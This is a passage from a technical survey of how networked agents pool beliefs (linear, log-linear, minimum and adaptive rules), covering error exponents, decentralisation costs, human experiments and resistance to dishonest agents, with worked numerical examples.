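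Under the log-linear rule, the others can protect themselves by giving agent 1 little weight. Suppose agent 2 has signals worth 0.3 nats and gives agent 1 a weight of 0.01. The influence weights are then 1/6 for agent 1 and 5/6 for agent 2, and the log-linear rate is 0.25, at least five times the linear rate.

Kayaalp and colleagues tested this effect in a simulated network of ten agents, one of them uninformed. As they raised a parameter that controls self-weight from 0.01 to 0.95, the rate under linear pooling fell drastically. The rate under log-linear pooling did not change, because the influence weights stayed equal. However, the parameter raised every agent's self-weight, so the test does not separate the effect of the uninformed agent's confidence from the effect of all agents giving less weight to their neighbors.

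Another simulation compared a network in which each agent had two neighbours with one in which each had three. The log-linear learning rate was 0.726 in both, while the linear rate was far lower and depended on the number of neighbours. When all agents were equally well informed, adding links slowed linear learning because it mixed more varied multipliers into each average. Making the agents' signals more alike narrowed the gap between the two rates, and the gap vanished when the signals were identical.

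### Confidence and accuracy

Someone who acts on whichever state seems most probable cares about the chance of being wrong. *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* argues that the rate at which false beliefs shrink is not a valid measure of that chance. If every agent squares its probabilities and rescales them, this rate doubles, but no agent's choices change. With a high enough power in place of the square, agents who record only whether each measurement exceeds a threshold would appear to learn faster than a Bayesian who sees every measurement in full.

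The rate describes only the average path of the log-odds, whereas mistakes come from the variation around it. To measure accuracy, researchers use the error exponent E. An agent's probability of favouring the wrong state after t periods shrinks like e^(−E·t), apart from factors that change more slowly. If the agents' signals are independent and the log-odds are close to a sum with weights v₁, …, vₙ, then E is the largest value, over all positive s, of

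−ln(average of e^(−s·v₁·y₁)) − … − ln(average of e^(−s·vₙ·yₙ))

where yⱼ is agent j's log-likelihood ratio in favour of the truth. For one farmer whose tests are right with probability p, this is −ln(2√(p(1 − p))), which gives 0.144 for Clara and 0.059 for Dev.

| Who decides | Rate at which belief in the false state shrinks | Error exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Clara alone | 0.549 | 0.144 |
| Log-linear rule, influence weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.443 | 0.189 |
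| Log-linear rule, equal influence weights | 0.390 | 0.203 |
| A Bayesian who sees every test | 0.780 | 0.203 |

Listening to Dev makes Clara less confident but more accurate, so it would be a mistake to judge the rules by the first column and advise her to ignore him.

The Bayesian's learning rate is the sum of the agents' divergences when their signals are independent, while the log-linear network only averages them. The error exponents can still match when all agents have equal influence and signals are independent across agents and periods. Equal influence requires that the weights each agent receives, including its own, sum to one, as the weights it gives do. Apart from the most recent signals, each agent's log-odds are then the Bayesian's divided by the number of agents, which does not change which state is ahead.

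If influence is unequal, each agent j can raise the likelihood of its signals to the power 1/vⱼ, where vⱼ is its influence weight. For Clara and Dev, whose weights are 2/3 and 1/3, the powers are 1.5 and 3. This cancels the unequal influence, so the network matches the Bayesian in both columns. Each agent has to know its own influence weight, which depends on the whole network.

When log-linear pooling divides the evidence by the number of agents, it gives a shared prior too much weight. In one simulation in *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning*, ten agents choose between two states, one of which has a true prior probability of 0.65. If every agent starts from 0.65, the rule counts the prior in full but only a tenth of the evidence, which multiplies the long-run error probability by about eight. Agents who know the true prior can avoid this increase by starting from 0.515 instead, which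 has a tenth of the log-odds of 0.65.

### What decentralisation costs

Two strategies with the same error exponent may have very different error probabilities. If one strategy's error probability is e^(−t) and another's is 100·e^(−t), they have the same exponent, but the second is always 100 times as likely to be wrong.

In *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (September 2026), Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues prove that distance alone causes a gap of this kind. Their benchmark is a central classifier that sees every signal immediately. In a network, an agent cannot yet know the latest signals of agents several steps away. Even if everyone passed on all their data, agent k would lack the last dⱼₖ signals from agent j, where dⱼₖ is the number of steps from j to k minus one. They show that no decentralised strategy can remove the resulting loss.

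An agent always lacks the same number of signals, however many it has received. The resulting loss persists because error probabilities shrink exponentially, and each missing signal raises them by a roughly constant factor. When people estimate a quantity instead, their average squared error shrinks only like 1/t, so the effect of a few missing measurements fades.

Suppose two states are equally probable, and all agents receive equally informative normal signals, each worth Δ nats. The ratio of the best possible decentralised error probability to the central classifier's then tends to

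exp[(Δ/4) · (d₁ₖ + … + dₙₖ)]

The agent's learning curve lags behind the central classifier's by the average of these distances. The following table applies the formula with Δ = 0.05. In the rings, each agent hears only from the one before it. In the random network, agents have about four neighbours on average, and the figures use an approximate formula for typical distances.

| Network | Delay, in periods | Smallest possible error ratio |
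|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | 0 | 1 |
| Ring of 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Ring of 25 | 11.0 | 31 |
| Ring of 50 | 23.5 | 2.4 million |
| Random network of 50 | 1.8 | 3 |

Carpentiero and colleagues describe the gap for the ring of 25 as about two orders of magnitude, but their formula gives a factor of 31. The delay grows in proportion to network size in a ring but only logarithmically in a random network. The delay is also easier to interpret than the error ratio. A central classifier with 50 signals a period is soon almost never wrong, so an error probability 2.4 million times larger may still be tiny.

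When agents differ in how much they know, an agent's distance from the well-informed ones matters most. In a simulation with 50 agents and three states, only five agents could tell all three states apart. Another agent made more errors when those five were far away than when they were its immediate neighbours, as the theory predicted.

#### Why the log-linear rule falls short of the limit

The standard log-linear rule does worse than this limit, even when its error exponent is optimal. For the same normal signals and equal influence, *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* gives its long-run error ratio as exp(ε), where

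ε = (Δ/4) · sum over agents j and past periods τ = 1, 2, … of (n·[Aᵗ]ₖⱼ − 1)², with the power t set to τ

The central classifier gives every signal a weight of one. In the network, with the log-odds rescaled by n, agent j's signal from τ periods ago has weight n·[Aᵗ]ₖⱼ, so ε sums the squared differences between these weights and one. A signal that has not yet arrived has weight zero and adds one to the sum. These terms produce the unavoidable loss in the previous formula. The rest of the sum comes from signals that have arrived but have too much or too little weight.

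In a ring of ten agents, each dividing its weight equally between itself and the agent it hears from, the two formulas give an error ratio of 20 for the log-linear rule and 1.6 for the best strategy. The loss is much smaller in better connected networks. In a simulated network of ten agents with two-way links, the rule's long-run error probability was 4% higher than the central classifier's for the best-placed agent and 47% higher for the worst-placed one.

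Agents can reach the limit by sharing likelihoods labelled by source. In each period, an agent sends its neighbours the likelihood of its own new signal under each state, along with the likelihoods it received in the previous period. Agents don't have to reveal their raw signals or understand how other agents' signals work. But each agent has to track information from every other agent, whereas under the log-linear rule it stores one belief and overwrites it. Carpentiero and colleagues leave open how much of the gap a rule with slightly more memory could close.

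### The minimum rule

Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, have agents combine beliefs by taking a minimum instead of an average. Each agent keeps a private belief, updated by Bayes' rule using only its own signals, and a public belief, which it shares. For each state, the agent takes the smallest of its private probability, its own previous public probability and its neighbours' previous public probabilities. It then rescales these minimums to sum to one, which gives its new public belief.

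Under the minimum rule, if one agent can rule out a false state, its low probability for that state spreads to everyone who hears from it, directly or through others. Mitra and colleagues prove that in a strongly connected network, every agent's belief in a false state shrinks at least as fast as the best-informed agent's would alone. The harmonic rule has the same guarantee when attention to neighbours fades slowly. In the example with one informed agent, whose signals are worth 0.3 nats, the minimum rule guarantees a rate of 0.3 whichever agent is informed, while the log-linear rule gives 0.2 or 0.1, depending on the agent.

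An unlucky run of signals could also give someone a low probability for the true state, and that low probability would spread too. This does not permanently destroy belief in the true state, because Bayesian updating on one's own signals almost surely never drives its probability to zero. After some point, every private and public probability for the true state is therefore above some positive floor. The minimum of several probabilities above the floor is also above it, and rescaling can only raise that minimum, because the minima never exceed the private probabilities and so sum to at most one.

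The minimum rule also works on less connected networks, as long as every agent who cannot tell two states apart can receive information, through some chain of agents, from one who can tell them apart. Unlike the log-linear rule of Nedić and colleagues, however, the minimum rule cannot in general handle cases where no single state explains everyone's signals.

#### Faster belief but more mistakes

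Mitra and colleagues simulated a network in which only one agent had informative signals, providing 0.087 nats per period. Under log-linear pooling, the rate of learning was a fifth of that with five agents and a tenth with ten, while the minimum rule's rate did not fall. They present the minimum rule's higher rate as a strict improvement on all earlier rules.

In log-linear networks where all agents had equal influence, adding uninformed members made everyone less confident, because their log-odds were divided by a larger number, but it didn't change the error exponent. When *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* compared decisions among three states, the minimum rule made more errors than the log-linear rule at essentially every point in time and had a worse error exponent. The linear rule's error probability also fell much more slowly than the log-linear rule's. The minimum rule probably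 makes more errors because it adopts the most pessimistic view of each state, so one agent's unlucky observations temporarily affect everyone.

The same pattern appeared in a star network, chosen to suit the minimum rule, with one informed agent in the centre and uninformed agents around it. Under the minimum rule, the informed agent decided as well as possible, but the uninformed agents did worse than they could have. Under the log-linear rule, suitable weights let them copy the centre's likelihood ratios without any loss from the network.

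#### Resisting hostile agents

A single liar could sabotage the unfiltered minimum rule by reporting a tiny probability for the true state, so Mitra and colleagues add a filter. They assume that each honest agent has at most f hostile neighbours and knows f but not who is hostile. For each state, an agent with at least 2f + 1 neighbours discards the f highest and f lowest reports, then takes the minimum of the remaining reports and its own private probability. An agent with fewer neighbours relies on its own signals.

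With f = 1 and neighbours who report 0.001, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a state, the agent discards 0.001 and 0.8. If its private probability is 0.65, the minimum of that and the reports it keeps is 0.6. Without discarding, the minimum would be 0.001. Because the agent discards the extremes, every report it keeps is either honest or lies between two honest ones.

All honest agents then learn the truth if the network has enough redundancy. For any two states, every group of agents who cannot tell them apart must include someone with at least 2f + 1 neighbours outside the group. Resistance also lowers the guaranteed learning rate, from the divergence of the best-informed agent to that of the worst-informed honest agent who can tell the states apart.

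In a simulation with nine agents and three states, one hostile agent gave the true state a probability of 0.1 and each false state 0.45 from period 20 on. Agents who used the linear or log-linear rule did not recover, while those who used the filtered minimum rule learned the truth.

#### Communicating less often

Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019), in *A Communication-Efficient Algorithm for Exponentially Fast Non-Bayesian Learning in Networks*, let agents who use the unfiltered rule exchange beliefs at ever longer intervals. The gap between exchanges grows by a factor of a each time. Every agent still learns the truth exponentially fast, but distance now reduces the guaranteed rate. If an agent is d steps away from one whose signals are worth D nats, its rate is at least

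D / a^(d + 1)

Each agent's guaranteed rate is the highest bound given by any informed agent. With a = 2, agents exchange beliefs only nine times in the first 1,000 periods. If the only informed agent has signals worth 0.3 nats, the guaranteed rate is 0.075 for its direct neighbours and 0.019 for agents three steps away. If agents communicate in every period, the guaranteed rate is 0.3 for everyone.

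## When the assumptions of the network model fail

The guarantees for the log-linear rule assume that agents average log-odds, understand their signals, influence one another in both directions and report honestly, and that the state never changes. Experiments with people only partly test the first assumption.

### Experiments with people

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran a guessing game with 665 villagers in India and 350 university students in Mexico City. Each game had seven players connected in a network. Each player received a private signal about which of two states was true and guessed the state, then repeatedly saw their neighbours' latest guesses and guessed again. They chose networks in which Bayesian players would behave differently from players who follow the majority of their neighbours' previous guesses, a coarse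 version of the DeGroot rule.

An estimated 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. The standard errors of these estimates are 13 and 18 percentage points, so the 40-point gap between the two populations is uncertain, at less than two standard errors of the difference. The table shows how often people did four things that Bayesian players would avoid in a group where everyone is Bayesian.

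| Behaviour | India | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a wrong guess that their close-knit group shared | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Did not copy a neighbour who could see everything they saw | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Reacted to neighbours' new guesses after learning which way most initial signals pointed | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Reacted to a neighbour who could see nothing that they could not | 93.1% | 61.4% |

The second row is weaker evidence than it appears. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on “Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks”*, proved that copying a neighbour is optimal only under a stronger condition than the original paper stated, so some people may have been right not to copy.

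The first row concerns what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. Suppose three friends all see one another, and each also sees one outsider. If all three guess wrong, each sees two wrong guesses and at most one right one, so friends who follow the majority never change their guesses. They could escape this if they exchanged probabilities instead of guesses. If each friend gave the truth a probability of 0.4 and each outsider gave it 0.9, equal weights on all four opinions would raise the friends to 0.56 under the log-linear pool and 0.525 under the linear pool, so they would guess correctly under either rule. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that in growing networks where clans remain common, some people stay wrong forever, whereas DeGroot agents who pass on exact beliefs all learn the truth.

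We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether people average probabilities or log-odds. When people see only which of two states their neighbours favour, both rules can reduce to majority voting. Experiments in which people exchange numerical estimates often have the same limitation. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe one by Corazzini and co-authors, in which people in networks of four tried to estimate the average of their initial signals and counted some signals twice. If everyone's belief is normally distributed with the same variance, the linear and log-linear pools have the same mean, so people's estimates would be the same under either rule.

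Double counting is easier to detect. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) had paid subjects guess a hidden state one after another in 130 sparse networks and 130 dense ones. The outcome measure, chosen in advance, was the accuracy of the last eight people in each group. They beat the accuracy they would have achieved alone by 12.6% in sparse networks but only 5.7% in dense ones (p = 0.024).

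People who treat every opinion as independent evidence would produce this pattern. Suppose everyone adds the log-odds of all the people they can see to those of their own signal. If each person sees only the one before, every signal is correctly counted once. If each person sees everyone before them, the tenth person counts the first signal 256 times and the ninth signal once. With equally informative normal signals, nobody in the second case is as accurate as someone with three independent signals, however long the line becomes. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) shows more generally that early agents gain too much influence when people reason this way, and that society can settle on the wrong answer or remain divided.

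But the density result is only indirect evidence of naive reasoning. Dasaratha and He find that extra links can also harm fully rational people, because they make it harder to separate the information of neighbours who share sources.

*A Comment on “Learning from Aggregated Opinion”* describes three online experiments by Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths (2024) on how people revise their beliefs after seeing aggregated opinions. The researchers compared a Bayesian model with two heuristics, one of which was upco, the multiplicative pool. The Bayesian model predicted people's updates best overall, although a heuristic described a substantial share of participants better. The experiments did not include the log-linear pool.

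A direct test of the log-linear formula would show people exact probabilities, some of them extreme. For example, the earlier reports of 0.5 and 0.001 pool to 0.25 under the linear rule but 0.03 under the log-linear rule. None of these experiments makes that comparison, so they support the idea that people ignore where opinions come from, but not the log-linear formula in particular.

### Uncertain signal models

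The log-linear rule also assumes that agents know how probable each signal is in each state, but they may have seen only a few past cases. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models*, Hare, Uribe and colleagues (2019) compare such an agent to someone who can roll several labelled dice a limited number of times, then receives an unlabelled die and has to decide which labelled dice it matches.

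Suppose a die has K faces, and the agent's R earlier rolls of one labelled die produced face k on r_k occasions. The agent has since rolled the unlabelled die n times and seen face k on n_k of them. If the next roll shows face k, the agent multiplies its belief that the two dice match by

[(r_k + n_k + 1)/(R + n + K)] ÷ [(n_k + 1)/(n + K)]

The first fraction estimates the probability of face k from both sets of rolls combined, as if the dice were the same. The second estimates it from the rolls of the unlabelled die alone. In a network, the agent multiplies the weighted geometric mean of its neighbours' beliefs in the same hypothesis by this factor. It starts with a belief of one and never rescales its beliefs to sum to one. A belief well above one supports the hypothesis, a belief well below one counts against it, and a belief near one is inconclusive.

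As the agent rolls the unlabelled die more often, its earlier rolls matter less and both fractions approach the die's true frequencies. The factor therefore tends to one, and the belief settles at a finite value above zero. The table gives this value for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, assuming the earlier tosses of each labelled coin matched that coin's true rate exactly.

| Earlier tosses of each labelled coin | Final belief in the 60% coin | Final belief in the 50% coin |
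|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 0.00000003 |

With only ten earlier tosses, both hypotheses keep some support even after a million new tosses. The new tosses establish that the unlabelled coin lands heads 60% of the time, but five heads in ten earlier tosses is weak evidence that the other coin lands heads at a different rate.

Rescaling the beliefs would hide this uncertainty and could favour the wrong answer. Suppose the agent has ten earlier tosses of the 60% coin and 100 of a 55% coin. Its final beliefs are 2.8 and 4.8, so rescaling would give the wrong coin a probability of 64% forever. Hare and colleagues avoid this by judging each hypothesis separately, so an agent may accept several or none.

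When all agents in a network have equal influence, their beliefs converge to the geometric mean of the beliefs they would each reach alone. The network therefore averages the earlier evidence as well as the new. Suppose 20 agents each have ten earlier tosses of their own 60% and 50% coins. Someone who held all their records would favour the true hypothesis by 87 to 1, but the agents in the network favour it by only 1.25 to 1.

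Hare and colleagues also tried arithmetic averaging, as in the DeGroot rule. The final beliefs are at least as high as under the log-linear rule, and they depend on the order in which signals arrive. In a simulation with 20 agents, arithmetic averaging could leave belief in a false hypothesis above one, which makes the threshold harder to interpret. With unlimited earlier evidence, both rules reject every false hypothesis, even if only one agent's signals contradict it.

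### Borrowed interpretations

People may also learn from others what a piece of evidence means. In *Contagious Misinterpretations*, agents share beliefs over one network and interpretations over another, where an interpretation is how probable an agent thinks each signal is under each hypothesis. In each period, they pool both log-linearly, then use the pooled interpretation to update on a new private signal by Bayes' rule. Interpretations change only through conversation, not in response to signals.

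All agents come to share one interpretation of each hypothesis, which is the log-linear pool of their initial interpretations, weighted by each agent's influence in the interpretation network. Their beliefs depend on the linear pool of the signal distributions they actually face, weighted by influence in the belief network. If one hypothesis, under the shared interpretation, has a smaller KL divergence from this mixture than any other, everyone becomes certain of it, even if it is false.

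The paper's example is a vaccine that 70% of people have received. In two communities, 40% of severe cases occur among the vaccinated, so the vaccine prevents about 71% of severe disease. The communities expect different things from a vaccine:

| | Share of severe cases vaccinated if the vaccine works | Share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Community 2 | 5% | 80% |

Community 1 reads the evidence correctly. Community 2 expects a working vaccine to be nearly perfect, so it judges each vaccinated case to be 16 times more probable if the vaccine doesn't work, and each unvaccinated case to be only 4.75 times more probable if it does. Although 60% of cases are unvaccinated, the average evidence as Community 2 reads it wrongly favors the hypothesis that the vaccine doesn't work, because 0.4 ln 16 ≈ 1.11 is more than 0.6 ln 4.75 ≈ 0.93.

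The communities' joint conclusion depends on which one has more influence in each network. The figures show the average change per period in the log-odds that the vaccine works when one community has 90% of the influence over beliefs and the other has 90% of the influence over interpretations.

| Leads beliefs | Leads interpretations | Sharing beliefs only | Sharing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | Community 2 | +0.14 | −0.12 |
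| Community 2 | Community 1 | −0.14 | +0.16 |

In the first case, sharing interpretations makes both communities certain that an effective vaccine does not work, nearly as fast as they would otherwise have learned the truth. In the second case, it keeps them from making the same mistake. Both effects can occur without either community seeing the other's data or receiving false evidence.

Sharing interpretations can do harm even if everyone starts out reading their own data correctly. Suppose that 50% of severe cases are vaccinated in community 1 and 5% in community 2, and that each community expects this of a working vaccine. If they share only beliefs, they learn that the vaccine works. If they also share interpretations, with community 2 leading on interpretations and community 1 on beliefs, they conclude that it fails, because community 1 now expects near-perfect protection but sees only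 moderate protection. When everyone starts with an accurate reading, sharing interpretations cannot make a group learn the truth if it would otherwise fail to, and it does no harm if everyone faces the same distribution of signals.

These results rely heavily on the assumption that data never change anyone's interpretation. A community that expected 5% and saw 40% for years would probably relax its standard, which is the paper's main stated limitation. The model is therefore more convincing for disputes that people settle quickly, or for evidence that they cannot easily check against their expectations.

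### One-way influence

The standard results require a strongly connected network, but a broadcaster can influence an audience without listening to it. In *Exponential Collapse of Social Beliefs over Weakly-Connected Heterogeneous Networks*, Matta, Santos and Sayed study log-linear networks in which some groups send information to others and receive none back. They prove that the senders' signals and influence alone determine which state the receivers finally believe, whatever the receivers observe.

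Suppose a listener gives its own belief a weight of 0.9 and a broadcaster's a weight of 0.1. The listener's own signals add an average of 0.5 to its log-odds for the truth each period, while the broadcaster's log-odds for the truth fall by 0.2 each period. The listener's average log-odds are then

x(t) = 7 − 0.2t − 7·0.9ᵗ

The listener's log-odds in favor of the truth rise to 2.6 after 12 periods, a probability of 0.93. They return to zero after about 34 periods and keep falling, so the listener becomes certain of the falsehood despite having much better evidence than the broadcaster.

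This happens because the listener's own signals fade. A signal from 20 periods ago has a weight of 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, and the total weight of all the listener's signals never exceeds 10. The broadcaster's accumulated log-odds can grow without limit, so giving the broadcaster less weight postpones the reversal but doesn't prevent it.

With several senders, the log-linear rule may lead a receiver to a state that none of them supports. Suppose two senders have equal influence on a receiver. One sees normal signals with mean 0 and the other sees normal signals with mean 2, both with variance 1. The hypotheses that the mean is 0 and that it is 2 each have an average divergence of 1 from the senders' signal distributions, while the hypothesis that it is 1 has an average divergence of 0.5. The receiver therefore becomes certain that the mean is 1. Matta and colleagues compare this to a person who bets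 on a draw after hearing some people predict a win for one football team and others a win for its opponent.

When two senders disagree, a log-linear receiver can become certain of a value between theirs, whereas a linear receiver divides its belief between the two sides. Whether this makes log-linear pooling more resistant to manipulation, as some claim, depends on the problem. If the senders have noisy views of the same quantity, the middle value may be sensible. If one sender is right and the other is lying, the log-linear receiver is certain of a wrong answer, while the linear receiver still gives the true one some probability. In a simulation with two groups of senders and three receivers, two receivers settled on a state that was true for nobody in the network, and the third adopted the state of one group of senders.

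### A state that changes

Suppose Clara and Dev have equal influence and test a new seed for 100 seasons in which it is better than the old one. Their log-odds rise by 0.39 a season on average, to about 39. If a new pest then makes the seed worse, their tests lower the log-odds by 0.39 a season on average, so they take about another 100 seasons to stop believing the new seed is better. Under the standard rule, a network reacts more slowly to a change the longer it has been right.

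Kayaalp and Sayed (2023), in *Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks*, describe an adaptive rule that Bordignon, Matta and Sayed proposed in 2021 to address this problem. Each agent partly discounts its old belief when it receives a signal:

intermediate beliefᵢ(θ) ∝ μᵢ(θ)^(1−δ) · ℓᵢ(signal given θ)^β

where δ is between zero and one and β is positive. The agents then pool their intermediate beliefs log-linearly, so their log-odds follow

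x(t+1) = A·[(1−δ)·x(t) + β·y(t+1)]

With δ = 0 and β = 1, this is the engineers' version of the standard rule. A larger δ makes old evidence fade faster. Once the agents have forgotten their initial beliefs, β scales all log-odds equally, so it affects their confidence but not which state they favour.

Clara alone shows the trade-off between speed and accuracy. The second column of the table gives the time her average log-odds take to go from their settled level back to zero after the state switches. The third gives roughly how often she favours the wrong state when the state has not changed for a long time and her tests are right 75% of the time.

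| δ | Periods to react | Share of the time wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 69 | Almost never |

The reaction time is ln 2 divided by −ln(1 − δ), no matter how long the previous state lasted. With δ = 0.5, Clara always favours whatever her latest test suggests, so she is wrong as often as the test. In a network, pooling averages out some of the random variation in the agents' signals, so the same δ usually reduces accuracy less.

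Agents who use the adaptive rule never become certain, as in any network with a factor below one on past log-odds, but that factor also lets them correct their beliefs when the state changes. An engineer has to choose δ by estimating how often the state changes, and no single value is best for a network that faces both sudden and gradual changes.

Simple rules also look more rational when the quantity being estimated changes over time. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) studies this case and finds that, in a steady state, agents' best responses closely resemble the DeGroot rule, with constant weights on neighbours' past estimates.

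### Dishonest agents

An extreme report shifts a log-linear average by its weight times its log-odds, so the possible damage has no upper limit. Suppose Dev once tells Clara that the probability the seed is better is one in a million, but privately keeps his honest belief. With their original trust weights, Clara gives his report a weight of 0.25, so it lowers her log-odds by about 3.5 compared with a report of one half. Her influence weight is two thirds, so two thirds of that drop remains in both farmers' log-odds. They gain an average of 0.443 a season, so the lie sets them back about five seasons. A report of one in a trillion would set them back about ten, and after a report of zero, no later evidence could raise their beliefs above zero.

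A liar who repeats the same report does more damage. Kayaalp and Sayed derive a formula for how the other agents' beliefs respond when one agent's belief never changes. In a strongly connected network that would otherwise learn the truth, the others' average log-odds then settle at

the fixed agent's log-odds + a term for the other agents' evidence

The fixed agent's log-odds count in full for everyone, even if nobody gives that agent much weight. Lower weights help only by making the second term larger. For the listener with a weight of 0.1 on the broadcaster and signals worth 0.5 a period, this term is 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the broadcaster always reports one in a million instead, the listener's log-odds settle at −13.8 + 5 = −8.8, and the listener is almost certain of the wrong state. Halving the weight on the broadcaster doubles the term to 10, which is still not enough to outweigh −13.8. A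 liar who makes the reports more extreme every period acts like the broadcaster in the earlier example, and no positive weight protects a listener if the reports become extreme fast enough.

The listener can reduce the damage by limiting how extreme a report can be. If the listener treats any probability below 1% as 1%, the repeated report counts as log-odds of −4.6, and the listener's average log-odds settle at 0.4, a probability of 0.60. The limit works here only because the listener's evidence is strong enough to outweigh the capped report. It also prevents an honest expert from communicating a well-founded probability of one in a million.

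Arithmetic averaging limits each report's effect without a cap. With a weight of 0.1 on the liar, the listener's pooled probability for the truth is at least 90% of the listener's own probability before pooling, whatever the liar says. However, learning is slower when everyone is honest. Under the adaptive rule, the effect of a single lie fades over time. With δ = 0.1, its effect on log-odds halves about every seven periods. The adaptive rule offers less protection from an agent who lies in every period.

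Agents can also discard the highest and lowest reports, as in the filtered minimum rule with one hostile neighbour, and then average the remaining log-odds. For the earlier reports of 0.001, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the full log-linear pool is 0.26 and the trimmed pool is 0.65. But trimming can remove the only well-informed neighbour's report as easily as a liar's, so it works only if several agents have similar information.

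Trimming log-odds can also give inconsistent results when there are three or more states. An agent may drop different reports when comparing A with B than when comparing B with C, so the trimmed log-odds for these two comparisons need not add up to the trimmed log-odds for A against C. The agent can avoid this by comparing every state with one reference state, but its final beliefs may depend on which state it chose.
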